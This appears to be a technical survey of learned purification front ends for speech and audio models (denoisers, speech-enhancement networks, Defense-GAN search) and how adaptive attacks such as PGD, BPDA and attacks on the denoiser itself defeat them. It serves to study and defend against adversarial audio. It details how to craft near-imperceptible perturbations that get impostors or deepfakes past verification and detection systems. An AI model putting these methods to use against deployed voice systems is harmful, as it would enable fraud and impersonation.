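# Learned purification front ends for speech and audio models, and how they fare against adaptive attacks

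## Adversarial audio and the idea of cleaning the input first

An adversarial audio example is a recording that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model produces the wrong output, while a person still hears the original content. A purification front end, or purifier, is a trained network that processes every recording before it reaches the model and tries to remove any such alteration. Researchers have built purifiers from noise-removal networks, from networks that rebuild the signal from a compressed form, and from diffusion models, which add noise to a recording and then remove it step by step. Purifiers can stop an attacker who does not know they exist. It is harder to say how well they work against an attacker who knows about them, and much of the evidence on this comes from work on images.

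In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) demonstrated an early attack on single spoken words. They took 500 one-second clips of ten commands and altered each clip nine times to try to make a small recogniser report each of the other nine commands, such as "no" for a recording of "yes". The alteration, or perturbation, changed only the eight lowest bits of some of the audio samples, and it worked in 87% of attempts. When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, 89% of their labels were still the original word.

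That last figure separates adversarial examples from other ways of abusing a voice system. Some earlier attacks on voice assistants played commands that people either could not hear or could not understand. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) distinguishes spoofing, which typically presents synthetic or replayed speech, from adversarial attacks, which manipulate the input to exploit the model's decision boundaries.

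### The tasks under attack

Keyword recognition is the smallest of the four tasks that matter here. The model picks one label from a short list, as when a phone detects its wake phrase. Models are usually tested on *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018), which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Each recording lasts a second or less and has 16,000 16-bit samples per second.

Transcription turns a whole sentence into text, which gives the attacker far more possible outputs to target. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made the DeepSpeech recogniser output phrases of their choosing. They searched for a perturbation that made the target phrase likely while staying under a loudness cap, and lowered the cap after each success. The attack produced the exact target for every pair of recording and phrase they tried, with perturbations on average 31 dB quieter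 than the recording. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or output nothing when given speech. People could still hear perturbations of this kind, so Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid them with auditory masking, in which a loud sound covers a quieter one near it. A listening study confirmed that the result was effectively imperceptible.

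In speaker verification, the model scores how similar a test recording is to an enrolment recording of a known person, and accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. The attacker wants an impostor accepted, or sometimes the real speaker rejected. Deepfake detection also compares a score with a threshold, but the attacker only wants a fake accepted as genuine. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, write this goal as s(v + δ) ≥ τ, where v is a fake recording that the detector catches, s is the "genuine" score and τ is the threshold. The attacker does not need to synthesise a better fake, only to find a small perturbation δ that raises the score to τ.

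### A network in front of the model

An undefended system applies the downstream model f to the recording x and computes f(x). The defended system first passes x through the purifier g, so it computes the composite function f(g(x)).

A purifier can clean either the raw waveform or its spectrogram, a grid of energy by time and frequency. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced AudioPure, the best-known audio purifier, in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They wrote its main version as F(Wave2Mel(Purifier(x))), where the purifier cleans the waveform x, Wave2Mel converts the result into a spectrogram, and F is a keyword classifier. They also tried converting the waveform first and then purifying the spectrogram. In both versions, the attacker adds the perturbation to the waveform.

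Purification is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It doesn't require retraining f, which matters when f is already deployed or belongs to someone else, and the same g can be used with several models. A purifier trained only on ordinary recordings also makes no assumption about the attack. Some purifiers lack this advantage. For example, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, train theirs on adversarial examples made against one particular verification network.

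The main alternative is adversarial training, which changes f itself. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate it as two nested searches. For each training example, the inner search finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer search adjusts the model's weights to lower that loss. The inner search has to run at every training step, the training has to be repeated for every model, and the protection tends to be strongest against the perturbations used in training. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026), training against hostile audio filters cut a detector's error under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised its error on clean recordings by between 1.1 and 3.8 percentage points. On a second set of recordings, an untuned version trained on additive noise instead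 did worse under the filter attack than the standard detector did (44.9% error against 37.2%).

Purifiers also have a drawback on clean input, since they alter recordings that nobody has attacked. This is especially serious for deepfake detection, because the faint artefacts that reveal a fake closely resemble what a purifier should remove. Kayhan and Yan therefore ask that a purifier make attacked fakes detectable again, keep clean fakes detectable, and still let genuine speech pass.

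### How large a perturbation may be

Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the whole recording, so a test fixes a budget, the maximum size of δ. Size is usually measured with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), measures the total change over the clip.

Wu and colleagues allow perturbations of up to 0.002 in L-infinity and 0.253 in L2, on a scale where full amplitude is 1. Sixteen-bit audio has 32,768 levels between silence and full amplitude, so an L-infinity limit of 0.002 lets the attacker move each sample up or down by about 66 levels. That limit is 20 · log₁₀(0.002), or −54 dB relative to full scale. Speech rarely fills the scale, however, and in a clip that peaks at a tenth of full amplitude, the same perturbation is only 34 dB below the peak, close to the 31 dB average of Carlini and Wagner's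 attack. Whether a listener notices a perturbation of a given size therefore depends on the recording.

The L2 figure follows from the L-infinity limit. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, and a perturbation that uses the full 0.002 on every sample has an L2 norm of 0.002 × √16,000 = 0.253. No perturbation within the L-infinity limit can have a larger L2 norm, so the L2 ball of radius 0.253 contains the whole L-infinity ball. It also allows perturbations that exceed the L-infinity limit. An attacker can change a sixteenth of the samples by 0.008 each, four times that limit, and leave the rest alone, or put the whole perturbation into one loud click of about 8,290 levels.

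A system's true accuracy under the best L2 attack at this radius therefore cannot exceed its true accuracy under the best L-infinity attack. Wu and colleagues trained a keyword classifier against L-infinity attacks and measured 71% accuracy under those and 65% under L2 attacks. They take the drop as a sign that adversarial training generalises poorly to other kinds of perturbation, but some drop was to be expected anyway because the L2 attacker had the larger budget.

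Whether the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball also depends on clip length. Bai and colleagues use bounds of 30 in L-infinity and 6,400 in L2, both in 16-bit units, so the containment holds only for clips shorter than about 2.8 seconds.

Norm budgets are a crude stand-in for what attackers can do, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They defend using them because a system that fails under small norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too, although withstanding those perturbations does not prove that a system will withstand realistic attacks.

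### Searching for the perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs a loss L that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y, and then climbs it in small steps. For an L-infinity budget ε the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each sample of the recording, the direction that raises the loss. The attacker moves each sample by the step size α in that direction, and Proj then clips any sample that is more than ε from its original value. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs, and Proj scales the whole perturbation back onto the L2 ball if its norm exceeds the budget. For a targeted attack, L increases as the model's output gets closer to the one the attacker chose.

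The undefended keyword classifier of Wu and colleagues falls from 100% accuracy to 3% after ten L-infinity attack steps and to 1% after twenty. Attacks on speaker verification need more steps. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the error of one undefended network rises from 1.25% to 27.9% after ten steps, 70.6% after fifty and 80.6% after two hundred. Stopping an attack early can therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

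Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They tested image classifiers without a purifier. PGD relies on accurate gradients, and a purifier can make them noisy or hard to compute.

### What the attacker knows

In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores the purifier g and raises the loss L(f(x + δ), y) using only the downstream model f. The tester then evaluates f(g(x + δ)). Because the perturbation δ is fitted to the fine detail of f, g only has to disturb it to defeat the attack.

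A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered recordings to the system and estimates a gradient from the scores it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Both can be dangerous. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the query attack FAKEBOB got impostors accepted by an undefended verification system in 76.6% of cases, though it was allowed a perturbation of 160 amplitude levels and PGD was allowed only 30. FAKEBOB is usually weaker than PGD when gradients are available. Against the undefended keyword classifier of Wu and colleagues, FAKEBOB reduced accuracy to 21% and PGD reduced it to 1%.

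*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, with full use of that knowledge. Against a purifier, the obvious adaptive attack is to search for a δ that increases L(f(g(x + δ)), y), using gradients through both g and f. This can require extra techniques, such as averaging gradients over several runs of a random purifier (expectation over transformation, EOT) or replacing a step that is hard to differentiate with a simpler one (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA).

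Only this last kind tests a defence whose design is public, since anyone can download a published purifier and differentiate through it. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A defender may keep small, easily replaced secrets, such as random noise drawn for each input, but may not keep the algorithm secret. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum".

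However, an attack described as adaptive may still be too weak to test a defence properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one with existing tools. One of the thirteen, Temporal Dependency, is an audio defence. The paper recommends attacking the entire defence as a whole and, above all, including any preprocessing steps, which would include a purifier.

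The audio papers use "white-box" inconsistently, which obscures some of this. The term should mean that the attacker knows everything, and Wu and colleagues do include the purifier. Kayhan and Yan give their white-box attacker full access to the detector but, unless they state otherwise, no knowledge of the purifier. Bai and colleagues also report their white-box results separately from a "defender-aware" test. The white-box columns in these last two papers therefore show oblivious attacks.

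### Measuring the damage

Keyword recognition systems are evaluated by robust accuracy, the share of recordings they still classify correctly under a stated attack and budget. The measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better search might find perturbations that the attack missed.

Speaker verification and deepfake detection use the equal error rate (EER). Raising the acceptance threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Guessing gives 50%, so the 80.6% above means that the attacked scores usually favor the wrong answer. A deployed system cannot adjust its threshold to suit the attack, so Bai and colleagues report FAKEBOB's success as a false acceptance rate.

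Word error rate (WER) measures transcription errors as the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. A recogniser that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%, and one that invents text can score more. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a WER of 164.2% for the Whisper recogniser on attacked Arabic speech. In a Portuguese example from the same paper, a sentence about a late train came out as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The strongest attack on undefended Whisper-small in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) aims to silence the recogniser instead, and it reaches 99.52% on English speech. The difference between the two scores has more to do with the kind of failure than with how much of the original sentence survived.

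An untargeted transcription attack only has to make the text wrong, so the tester measures the output's WER against what the speaker said, and the defender wants it to be low. Counting wrong transcripts would be useless here. Carlini and Wagner point out that changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" does little for an attacker, yet the transcript is wrong and has a WER of 50%.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to transcribe a particular phrase, so success is measured against that phrase. Carlini and Wagner count only exact matches. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) computes the WER against the attacker's phrase, so zero means a perfect attack and higher is better for the defender. A purifier that turns the attacker's command into gibberish stops the attack and scores well on this measure, but it scores badly when its output is compared with the speaker's own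 sentence, which is still lost.

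## Denoising autoencoders and speech-enhancement networks

The most direct way to build a purifier is to treat the adversarial perturbation as noise and train a network to remove it. Speech engineers already had networks that remove noise from phone calls, hearing-aid audio and recordings, a task they call speech enhancement. A denoising autoencoder does the same job using an encoder that compresses the corrupted input and a decoder that rebuilds a clean version from the compressed form.

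To train a purifier g, developers corrupt each clean recording x to get x̃, then adjust g's weights to bring its output x̂ = g(x̃) close to x. The corruption is usually additive noise n, so x̃ = x + n. Training doesn't require transcripts, labels, or the downstream model f.

Some denoisers work on the waveform and others on the spectrogram. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) compare two ways of producing a clean spectrogram. A direct-mapping network outputs the clean spectrogram itself, while a masking network computes a grid of multipliers M(X) and multiplies the noisy spectrogram X by it, cell by cell. The multipliers should be close to 0 where noise dominates and to 1 where speech does.

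Conv-TasNet applies masking to waveforms. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of it in front of a speech recogniser. In that version, one convolutional layer turns each stretch of 16 samples into 128 learned features, a stack of 16 further layers computes a mask for those features, and a last layer turns the masked features back into sound. A U-Net instead reduces the time resolution in stages and then restores it, with skip connections that carry fine detail from each reducing stage to the matching restoring stage. The DEMUCS denoiser is a waveform U-Net with a sequence model after its encoder.

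### What the losses reward

The loss defines what "close to x" means. Makarov and colleagues use the squared error, summed over every cell of the spectrogram. Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, add three losses together to train a DEMUCS purifier. Their reconstruction loss is the total absolute difference between samples:

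L₁ = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

Losses on individual samples are sensitive to timing. A delay of a few milliseconds can produce a very large squared error with almost no effect on intelligibility, as Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues point out in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025). Sreeram and colleagues therefore also compare the magnitudes of the two spectrograms, which leave out phase. If S holds the magnitudes for x and Ŝ those for x̂, the spectrogram loss is

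L(STFT) = ‖S − Ŝ‖ / ‖S‖ + (1/N) Σ |log S − log Ŝ|

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and N adjusts for the length of the clip. Loud cells dominate the first term, while the logarithm gives quiet cells more weight in the second. The trainer adds up this loss for windows of 240, 600 and 1,200 samples, since shorter windows give more precise timing and longer windows give more precise pitch. Joshi and colleagues train their Conv-TasNet with the same two terms.

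The third loss is a feature loss, which compares the activations of a second network Φ on the two recordings:

D = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̂)‖₁

Earlier work trained Φ on people's judgements of whether two recordings sounded the same, so D should be small when a listener would hear no difference. This makes D a perceptual loss. Sreeram and colleagues give all three losses a weight of 0.45.

None of these losses depends on f. They are low when the average error is small, but an adversarial perturbation is already small, and it changes f's output because it points in a direction to which f is sensitive. A denoiser can therefore do well on all three losses and still leave in the part of the perturbation that changes f's output.

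### Ordinary noise, stored attacks and missing pieces

The corruption used in training matters as much as the loss function. *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes a U-Net trained on clean speech mixed with 40 kinds of everyday noise. Self-attention lets the network use other parts of the recording when it reconstructs a given moment. On everyday noise, the network raised PESQ, a standard score of speech quality, from 1.97 to 2.88.

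The same network reduced the quality and intelligibility of adversarial speech. PESQ fell from 1.31 to 1.18 and an intelligibility score fell from 0.84 to 0.81, even though the signal-to-noise ratio (the level of the speech relative to the noise) rose from −1.5 to 7.7 dB. The network seems to have removed much of the added sound but also damaged the speech. When Yang and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training set, PESQ on adversarial speech rose to 2.78 and intelligibility to 0.90.

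In tests by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training of the DeepSpeech recogniser reduced attack success far more than the U-Net purifier did. The attack, which aimed to make the recogniser output "open the door", succeeded in 90.2% of trials with neither defence, 83.1% with the U-Net alone, 27.3% with adversarial training alone, and 18.2% with both.

Joshi and colleagues attacked the undefended recogniser f with 10 to 200 PGD steps under a range of budgets, saved the results, and trained their denoiser g entirely on these stored examples to map each one back to its original recording. Storing the examples makes long attacks practical because each attack runs only once. However, these are all oblivious attacks, computed on f alone, so the training set contains no perturbations computed against f(g(x)), which an attacker will target once the denoiser is in place.

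Front ends can also be trained without noise or attacks. TERA, a self-supervised speech model, learns from unlabelled recordings by repairing deliberate damage to them. *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models* (2021) describes a training procedure that alters blocks of time, removes blocks of frequency channels and changes some magnitudes at random. The model learns to reconstruct the original under an L1 loss. The paper passes recordings through several such models in a row before speaker verification.

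Wu and Li (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, use self-supervised models both to purify attacked recordings and to detect them. They treat the perturbation as a kind of noise, so the defence does not depend on knowing the attack algorithm. This helps against unfamiliar attacks, but it leaves open how well the defence works when the attacker optimises the perturbation against the purifier as well.

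### A test without gradients

Sreeram and colleagues tested their denoiser on the Kenansville attack, which uses no gradients. The attack splits a recording into its frequency components with a Fourier transform, discards those below an amplitude threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. Its strength is measured by the ratio of speech to distortion in decibels, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

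One defence used a public DEMUCS model fine-tuned on speech with faint white and pink noise. Under attack at 20 dB, DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 27.7% without a defence, 21.7% with the original denoiser and 19.9% after fine-tuning with a perceptual loss. At 10 dB, the error rate was 83.4% without a defence, 70.4% with the original denoiser and 71.3% with the fine-tuned one. Errors on clean speech barely changed (9.9% against 10.0%). MP3 compression, tested as a simpler purifier, raised the error rate at every attack strength and on clean speech.

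Sreeram and colleagues' denoiser cut the error under the 20 dB attack by 28% and barely raised the error on clean speech, which is an advantage over adversarial training. In earlier work they cite, adversarial training cut the error under that attack by about 36% but nearly doubled the error on clean speech.

Still, the test provides little evidence about robustness to an attacker who optimises. At a given strength, the components that Kenansville discards depend only on the recording, so the altered clip is the same with or without a denoiser in front of the recogniser. The attacker does not try again after the denoiser has repaired the clip, and the attack does not target a particular phrase. The results show that the denoiser can restore some speech after harsh filtering, which is close to what speech enhancement normally does, but they cannot show whether a small perturbation exists that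 survives the denoiser. Sreeram and colleagues leave white-box attacks to future work.

### Why a denoiser only adds layers

A deterministic, differentiable denoiser gives the attacker everything needed to search for such a perturbation. Write z = g(x + δ) for the purified recording. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is

∇δ L(f(g(x + δ)), y) = Jᵀ ∇z L(f(z), y)

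J is the Jacobian of g at x + δ, a table of how much each output sample changes when each input sample changes. The factor on the right is the gradient that an oblivious attacker already computes, except that the adaptive attacker evaluates it at the purified recording. Multiplying by Jᵀ takes one backward pass through g. For a one-second clip, J would have 16,000 × 16,000 entries, but the attacker never has to build it, because backpropagation works through the layers of g one at a time, as it does with f. The attacker can therefore treat f(g(x)) as a single network with more layers. Training the denoiser required the same kind of backward pass, so the code already exists.

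The formula also shows why a denoiser that completely stops an oblivious attack can barely weaken an adaptive one. To first order, a small perturbation δ changes the loss by vᵀJδ, where v = ∇z L. The oblivious attacker chooses δ without regard to J, and the denoiser may have learned to suppress that kind of δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the adaptive attacker can choose δ = ε · sign(Jᵀv), which increases the loss by ε‖Jᵀv‖₁, the largest first-order increase possible within the budget.

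To be safe, the denoiser would have to keep Jᵀv close to zero for every perturbation within the budget, on every recording. It cannot make J small everywhere, because it has to pass speech through. In a masking network with output M(x) ⊙ x, for example, the Jacobian is diag(M(x)) + diag(x) · J_M(x), where J_M is the Jacobian of the mask. The attacker can send the perturbation through wherever the mask is open, and can also use it to change the mask. A network could in principle learn to be insensitive only in the directions that affect f's output, but a reconstruction loss does not train it to do so.

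Yang and colleagues report the most favourable adaptive result for a denoiser. When the attacker optimised against the U-Net and DeepSpeech together, the attack still reached 100% success, but the signal-to-noise ratio had to drop from 7.6 dB to −2.2 dB. The noise was then louder than the speech, so people would certainly notice it. However, they tested only one attack method, aimed at one short phrase, and the perturbation also had to survive playback through a loudspeaker, which requires loud noise even without a defence. The −2.2 dB figure therefore applies only to the attack they ran, and a better search could succeed with less noise.

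### Training the denoiser against adaptive attacks

Joshi and colleagues made a more thorough comparison. Their recogniser was trained on 960 hours of read speech, and they attacked it on 100 test recordings. Every attack was adaptive, with gradients computed through the defence, and aimed to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase about as long as the real sentence.

Since the denoiser trained on stored examples is open to such attacks, they also tried joint adversarial fine-tuning. This applies the nested searches of adversarial training to the whole defended system:

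min over the weights of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) ]

In one version they updated the weights of both networks. In another they froze the recogniser and updated only the denoiser.

The table gives word error rates for an L-infinity budget of 0.01, five times the limit that Wu and colleagues use for AudioPure. The first three columns measure errors against what the speaker said. The last column measures them against the attacker's phrase, so a higher rate there is better for the defender. Every defended system also adds faint random noise to the input.

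| System | Clean | 7 PGD steps | 500 PGD steps | 500 steps, against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53 | 63.63 | 97.81 | 40.71 |
| Random noise only | 4.78 | 65.68 | 101.41 | 16.37 |
| Denoiser trained on stored examples | 4.63 | 40.61 | 94.05 | 55.40 |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 4.97 | 40.42 | 68.84 | 91.07 |
| Both fine-tuned together | 5.17 | 12.19 | 62.36 | 97.94 |
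| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.70 | 10.29 | 25.40 | 100.05 |

After 500 PGD steps, the error with the denoiser trained on stored examples is 94% and the speaker's sentence is lost, although the denoiser looks useful when the attack runs for only seven steps. The denoiser makes it harder to insert a chosen phrase, but part of the attacker's phrase still comes through. Against a single gradient step at the same budget, it raises the error to 21.7%, from 11.6% with no defence.

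Joint fine-tuning helps greatly, especially when the recogniser stays frozen. With a frozen recogniser, the error after 500 steps is 25% at the smaller budget and 83% at the larger one, 0.1, and the attacker's phrase never appears at either. The abstract's improvement of 45 percentage points is the average of a 72-point gain at the smaller budget and an 18-point gain at the larger one. The abstract also reports a 22.3% "increase" in error under seven-step PGD, but the results show a decrease of that size, averaged over five budgets.

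Why freezing the recogniser works better is unclear. Joshi and colleagues wanted to avoid overfitting it to adversarial examples and harming it on clean speech, yet the frozen version has a higher error rate on clean speech than the unfrozen one. They also expected the denoiser to need less training because it is much smaller, which seems a more plausible reason.

Even the 25% figure could be too optimistic. The attack aimed to produce a particular phrase rather than as many errors as possible. The added noise also makes each gradient random, and Joshi and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over several runs. The error more than doubled between 7 and 500 steps, and they tested nothing in between, so it may not have levelled off.

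Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on spoken digits, with perturbations limited to 0.002. They trained a Conv-TasNet denoiser on stored attacks against their keyword classifier, then fine-tuned it jointly with the classifier, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 98% on clean recordings but 13% after ten PGD steps and 1% after seventy, no better than with no defence. After fine-tuning, it was 90% on clean recordings, 52% after ten steps and 41% after seventy.

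In both experiments, a denoiser trained on stored attacks gave almost no protection, and joint fine-tuning gave some. The results differ on whether it is better to train the denoiser or the downstream model. Joshi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned denoiser with a frozen recogniser clearly beat the fine-tuned recogniser. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained classifier with no purifier scored 72% after seventy steps, compared with 41% for the denoiser. But they were testing the denoiser as a rival to AudioPure, for which they report 84%, and fine-tuned it for only 1,000 updates of 20 recordings each. More training might have narrowed its gap with the classifier.

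Joint fine-tuning also makes purifiers less attractive, because a denoiser trained on f's loss under attacks against f is specific to f. The method is in effect adversarial training in which the trainable layers are at the front of the system.

### Attacking the denoiser itself

An attacker who only wants to ruin a transcript may be able to do so by attacking the denoiser alone. Schwarzer and colleagues used PGD to make the output of four open-source denoisers less intelligible. They kept each perturbation at least 12 dB below the level at which a model of hearing predicts that the recording would mask it. The attacks could make all four denoisers output gibberish, even when the original recording had almost no background noise. One of the four was Demucs, whose published design Sreeram and colleagues used as a purifier.

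A listening test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers confirmed the result for three of the denoisers. The listeners could transcribe the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising, but got almost no words right afterwards. When asked to tell attacked recordings from the originals, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. If such a denoiser is placed in front of a recogniser, the attack can destroy the speaker's words before the audio reaches the recogniser. The purifier is then a second target, and keeping f secret would not protect the system.

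The fourth denoiser, Full-SubNet+, resisted the attack better because the gradients through it often reached magnitudes of 10³⁰ or more, which made the attack's search numerically unstable. Schwarzer and colleagues regard this as gradient masking, which an attacker could probably get around. They found no sign that larger denoisers were more robust.

The attack has practical limits. Each perturbation was made for one recording and took about an hour to compute on one graphics processor. Perturbations made for one denoiser generally failed on the others, and a single perturbation meant for many recordings did little harm. Attempts to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence raised the intelligibility scores for that sentence, but people could barely hear it.

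Makarov and colleagues had more success with chosen sentences because they allowed louder perturbations. For each of 100 pairs of recordings, they tried to make the denoiser turn the first into the second, then transcribed the output with Whisper. With a perturbation about 13 dB quieter than the input, the transcript's error against the attacker's sentence was 20% for the direct-mapping network and 23% for the masking network. When they made the perturbation 32 dB quieter, the error for direct mapping rose to 117%, so the attack failed.

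They also attacked a diffusion model trained for speech enhancement, which draws fresh random noise at every step. It was harder to control, with an error of 80% against the attacker's sentence under the same energy budget. Some of that resistance came from the randomness, which an ordinary denoiser lacks. In a separate test with no limit on the perturbation, fixing the noise in advance cut the attacker's error from 47% to 27%.

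Attackers can even learn to get past a denoiser in real time. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, trained a network to protect people from eavesdropping software by playing a quiet sound while they talk. Because the sound has to arrive together with words not yet spoken, the network listens to two seconds of speech and predicts a perturbation for the half-second that it will have to cover. When they put a denoiser in front of DeepSpeech, they kept both models fixed and retrained the attack network a to maximise

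E[ L(f(g(x + a(past speech))), y) ]

The denoiser removed white noise so well that the word error rate was 12.2% even when the noise had more than twelve times the amplitude of the learned attack, compared with 12.1% without noise. The retrained attack raised the error rate to 47.0%, but the original attack had raised it to 80.2% without the denoiser, so the denoiser still reduced the damage.

Chiquier and colleagues also ran 30 steps of PGD through the denoiser, with the whole recording available in advance and the same limit on amplitude. PGD should have had the advantage because it did not need to predict anything, but it reached an error of only 28.0%. The retrained network reached a higher error, which proves that stronger perturbations existed within the limit and PGD missed them. If they had tested the denoiser with PGD alone, it would have looked considerably more robust than it was.

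## Rebuilding the signal with GANs, vocoders and neural codecs

A denoiser edits the recording it receives, so parts of an adversarial perturbation can remain in the output. Other purifiers build a new signal with a generator trained on clean data. The generator can produce only a limited set of signals, and the purifier replaces the input with a close match from that set. The hope is that none of these signals carries an adversarial perturbation.

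The generator often comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called the latent vector, into a signal, and a discriminator learns to tell generated signals from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this training, not to attacks.

### Searching for the nearest signal

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, introduced the method for images. They train G on clean images and then keep its weights fixed. To purify an input x, the system runs a search:

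1. Draw a random latent vector z₀.
2. Measure the reconstruction error r(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
3. Take L gradient steps that reduce the error, zₗ₊₁ = zₗ − η∇r(zₗ), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat from R different starting vectors and keep the latent vector z* with the lowest error.
5. Pass G(z*) to the classifier in place of x.

The main tests used 200 steps and ten restarts. Accuracy depended strongly on the number of restarts because the error has many local minima. More steps improved accuracy on clean images, but under attack accuracy rose and then fell after a certain number of steps. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to the search reproducing some of the adversarial noise. The generator can therefore produce at least part of a perturbation, even though it was trained only on clean images.

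On handwritten digits, a single gradient step of size 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. With Defense-GAN, accuracy under attack was 98.8%. Samangouei and colleagues gave this attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the random starting vectors. They argued that the search protects the system because an attacker has to "un-roll" it and carry the gradient back through all L steps.

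### Why a search only hides the weakness

Differentiating one search step with respect to the input gives

∂zₗ₊₁/∂x = (I − ηHₗ) ∂zₗ/∂x + 2ηJᵀ

where Hₗ holds the second derivatives of r with respect to z, and J is the Jacobian of G at zₗ. Over 200 steps the attacker multiplies up to 200 matrices of the form I − ηHₗ, so the gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up, and the memory needed grows with L. The restarts add sudden jumps, since a tiny change in x can make a different starting vector win.

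These obstacles make the gradient hard to compute, but they don't determine whether a successful perturbation exists. Suppose the search always found the best z and G could reproduce the input almost exactly. The Jacobian of the whole purifier would then be close to

P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

which is the projection onto the directions in which G's output can move. The purifier would remove any part of the perturbation at right angles to those directions and pass the rest at full strength. If G turns 128 numbers into a 128 × 128 grid, a random perturbation keeps on average only 1/128 of its energy. This is real protection against random noise, and often against an oblivious attack. An attacker who stays within the 128 open directions loses nothing, and the classifier has to respond to some of them, because they include the changes that turn one digit into another.

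The attacker can also avoid unrolling the search. One way is to look for a latent vector z′ whose output G(z′) is within the perturbation budget of the original image but fools the classifier, and submit G(z′). An ideal search would return G(z′) unchanged, since its reconstruction error is zero. Another way is BPDA, in which the attacker runs the real purifier forwards but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients, because its output is meant to be close to its input. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) state in *Class-Conditional Defense GAN Against End-to-End Speech Attacks* that BPDA can easily disrupt Defense-GAN.

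In Defense-GAN's own results, black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones. This is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack should do at least as much damage. On small images of clothing, a black-box attack built on a substitute model left one defended classifier with 47.9% accuracy, while the white-box version of the same attack left it with 87.9%. The pattern held for all four classifiers tested both ways, on digits as well as clothing. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the low black-box accuracy on clothing to the size of the perturbation, which makes some images hard to recognise even for people. But the white-box attack used the same size, so gradient masking is the more likely explanation.

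### Defence GANs for transcription

Esmaeilpour and colleagues adapted the search to speech recognition. Their purifier converts a recording into a wavelet spectrogram, resizes it to 128 × 128, and looks for a latent vector of 128 numbers from which the generator produces a similar spectrogram. It measures similarity by the chordal distance between the two spectrograms' eigenvalues instead of comparing them cell by cell. The same researchers had earlier found that this distance separates adversarial spectrograms from both clean and noisy ones. The generator is class-conditional, meaning it also receives a learned code for a class label.

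To turn the generated spectrogram back into sound, the purifier needs phase, the timing information that a spectrogram leaves out. It takes the phase from the input recording because synthetic phase adds audible hiss. But an attack also perturbs the input's phase, and this part of the perturbation never passes through the generator. Reusing the input's phase also gives the attacker a differentiable path through the purifier that avoids the search.

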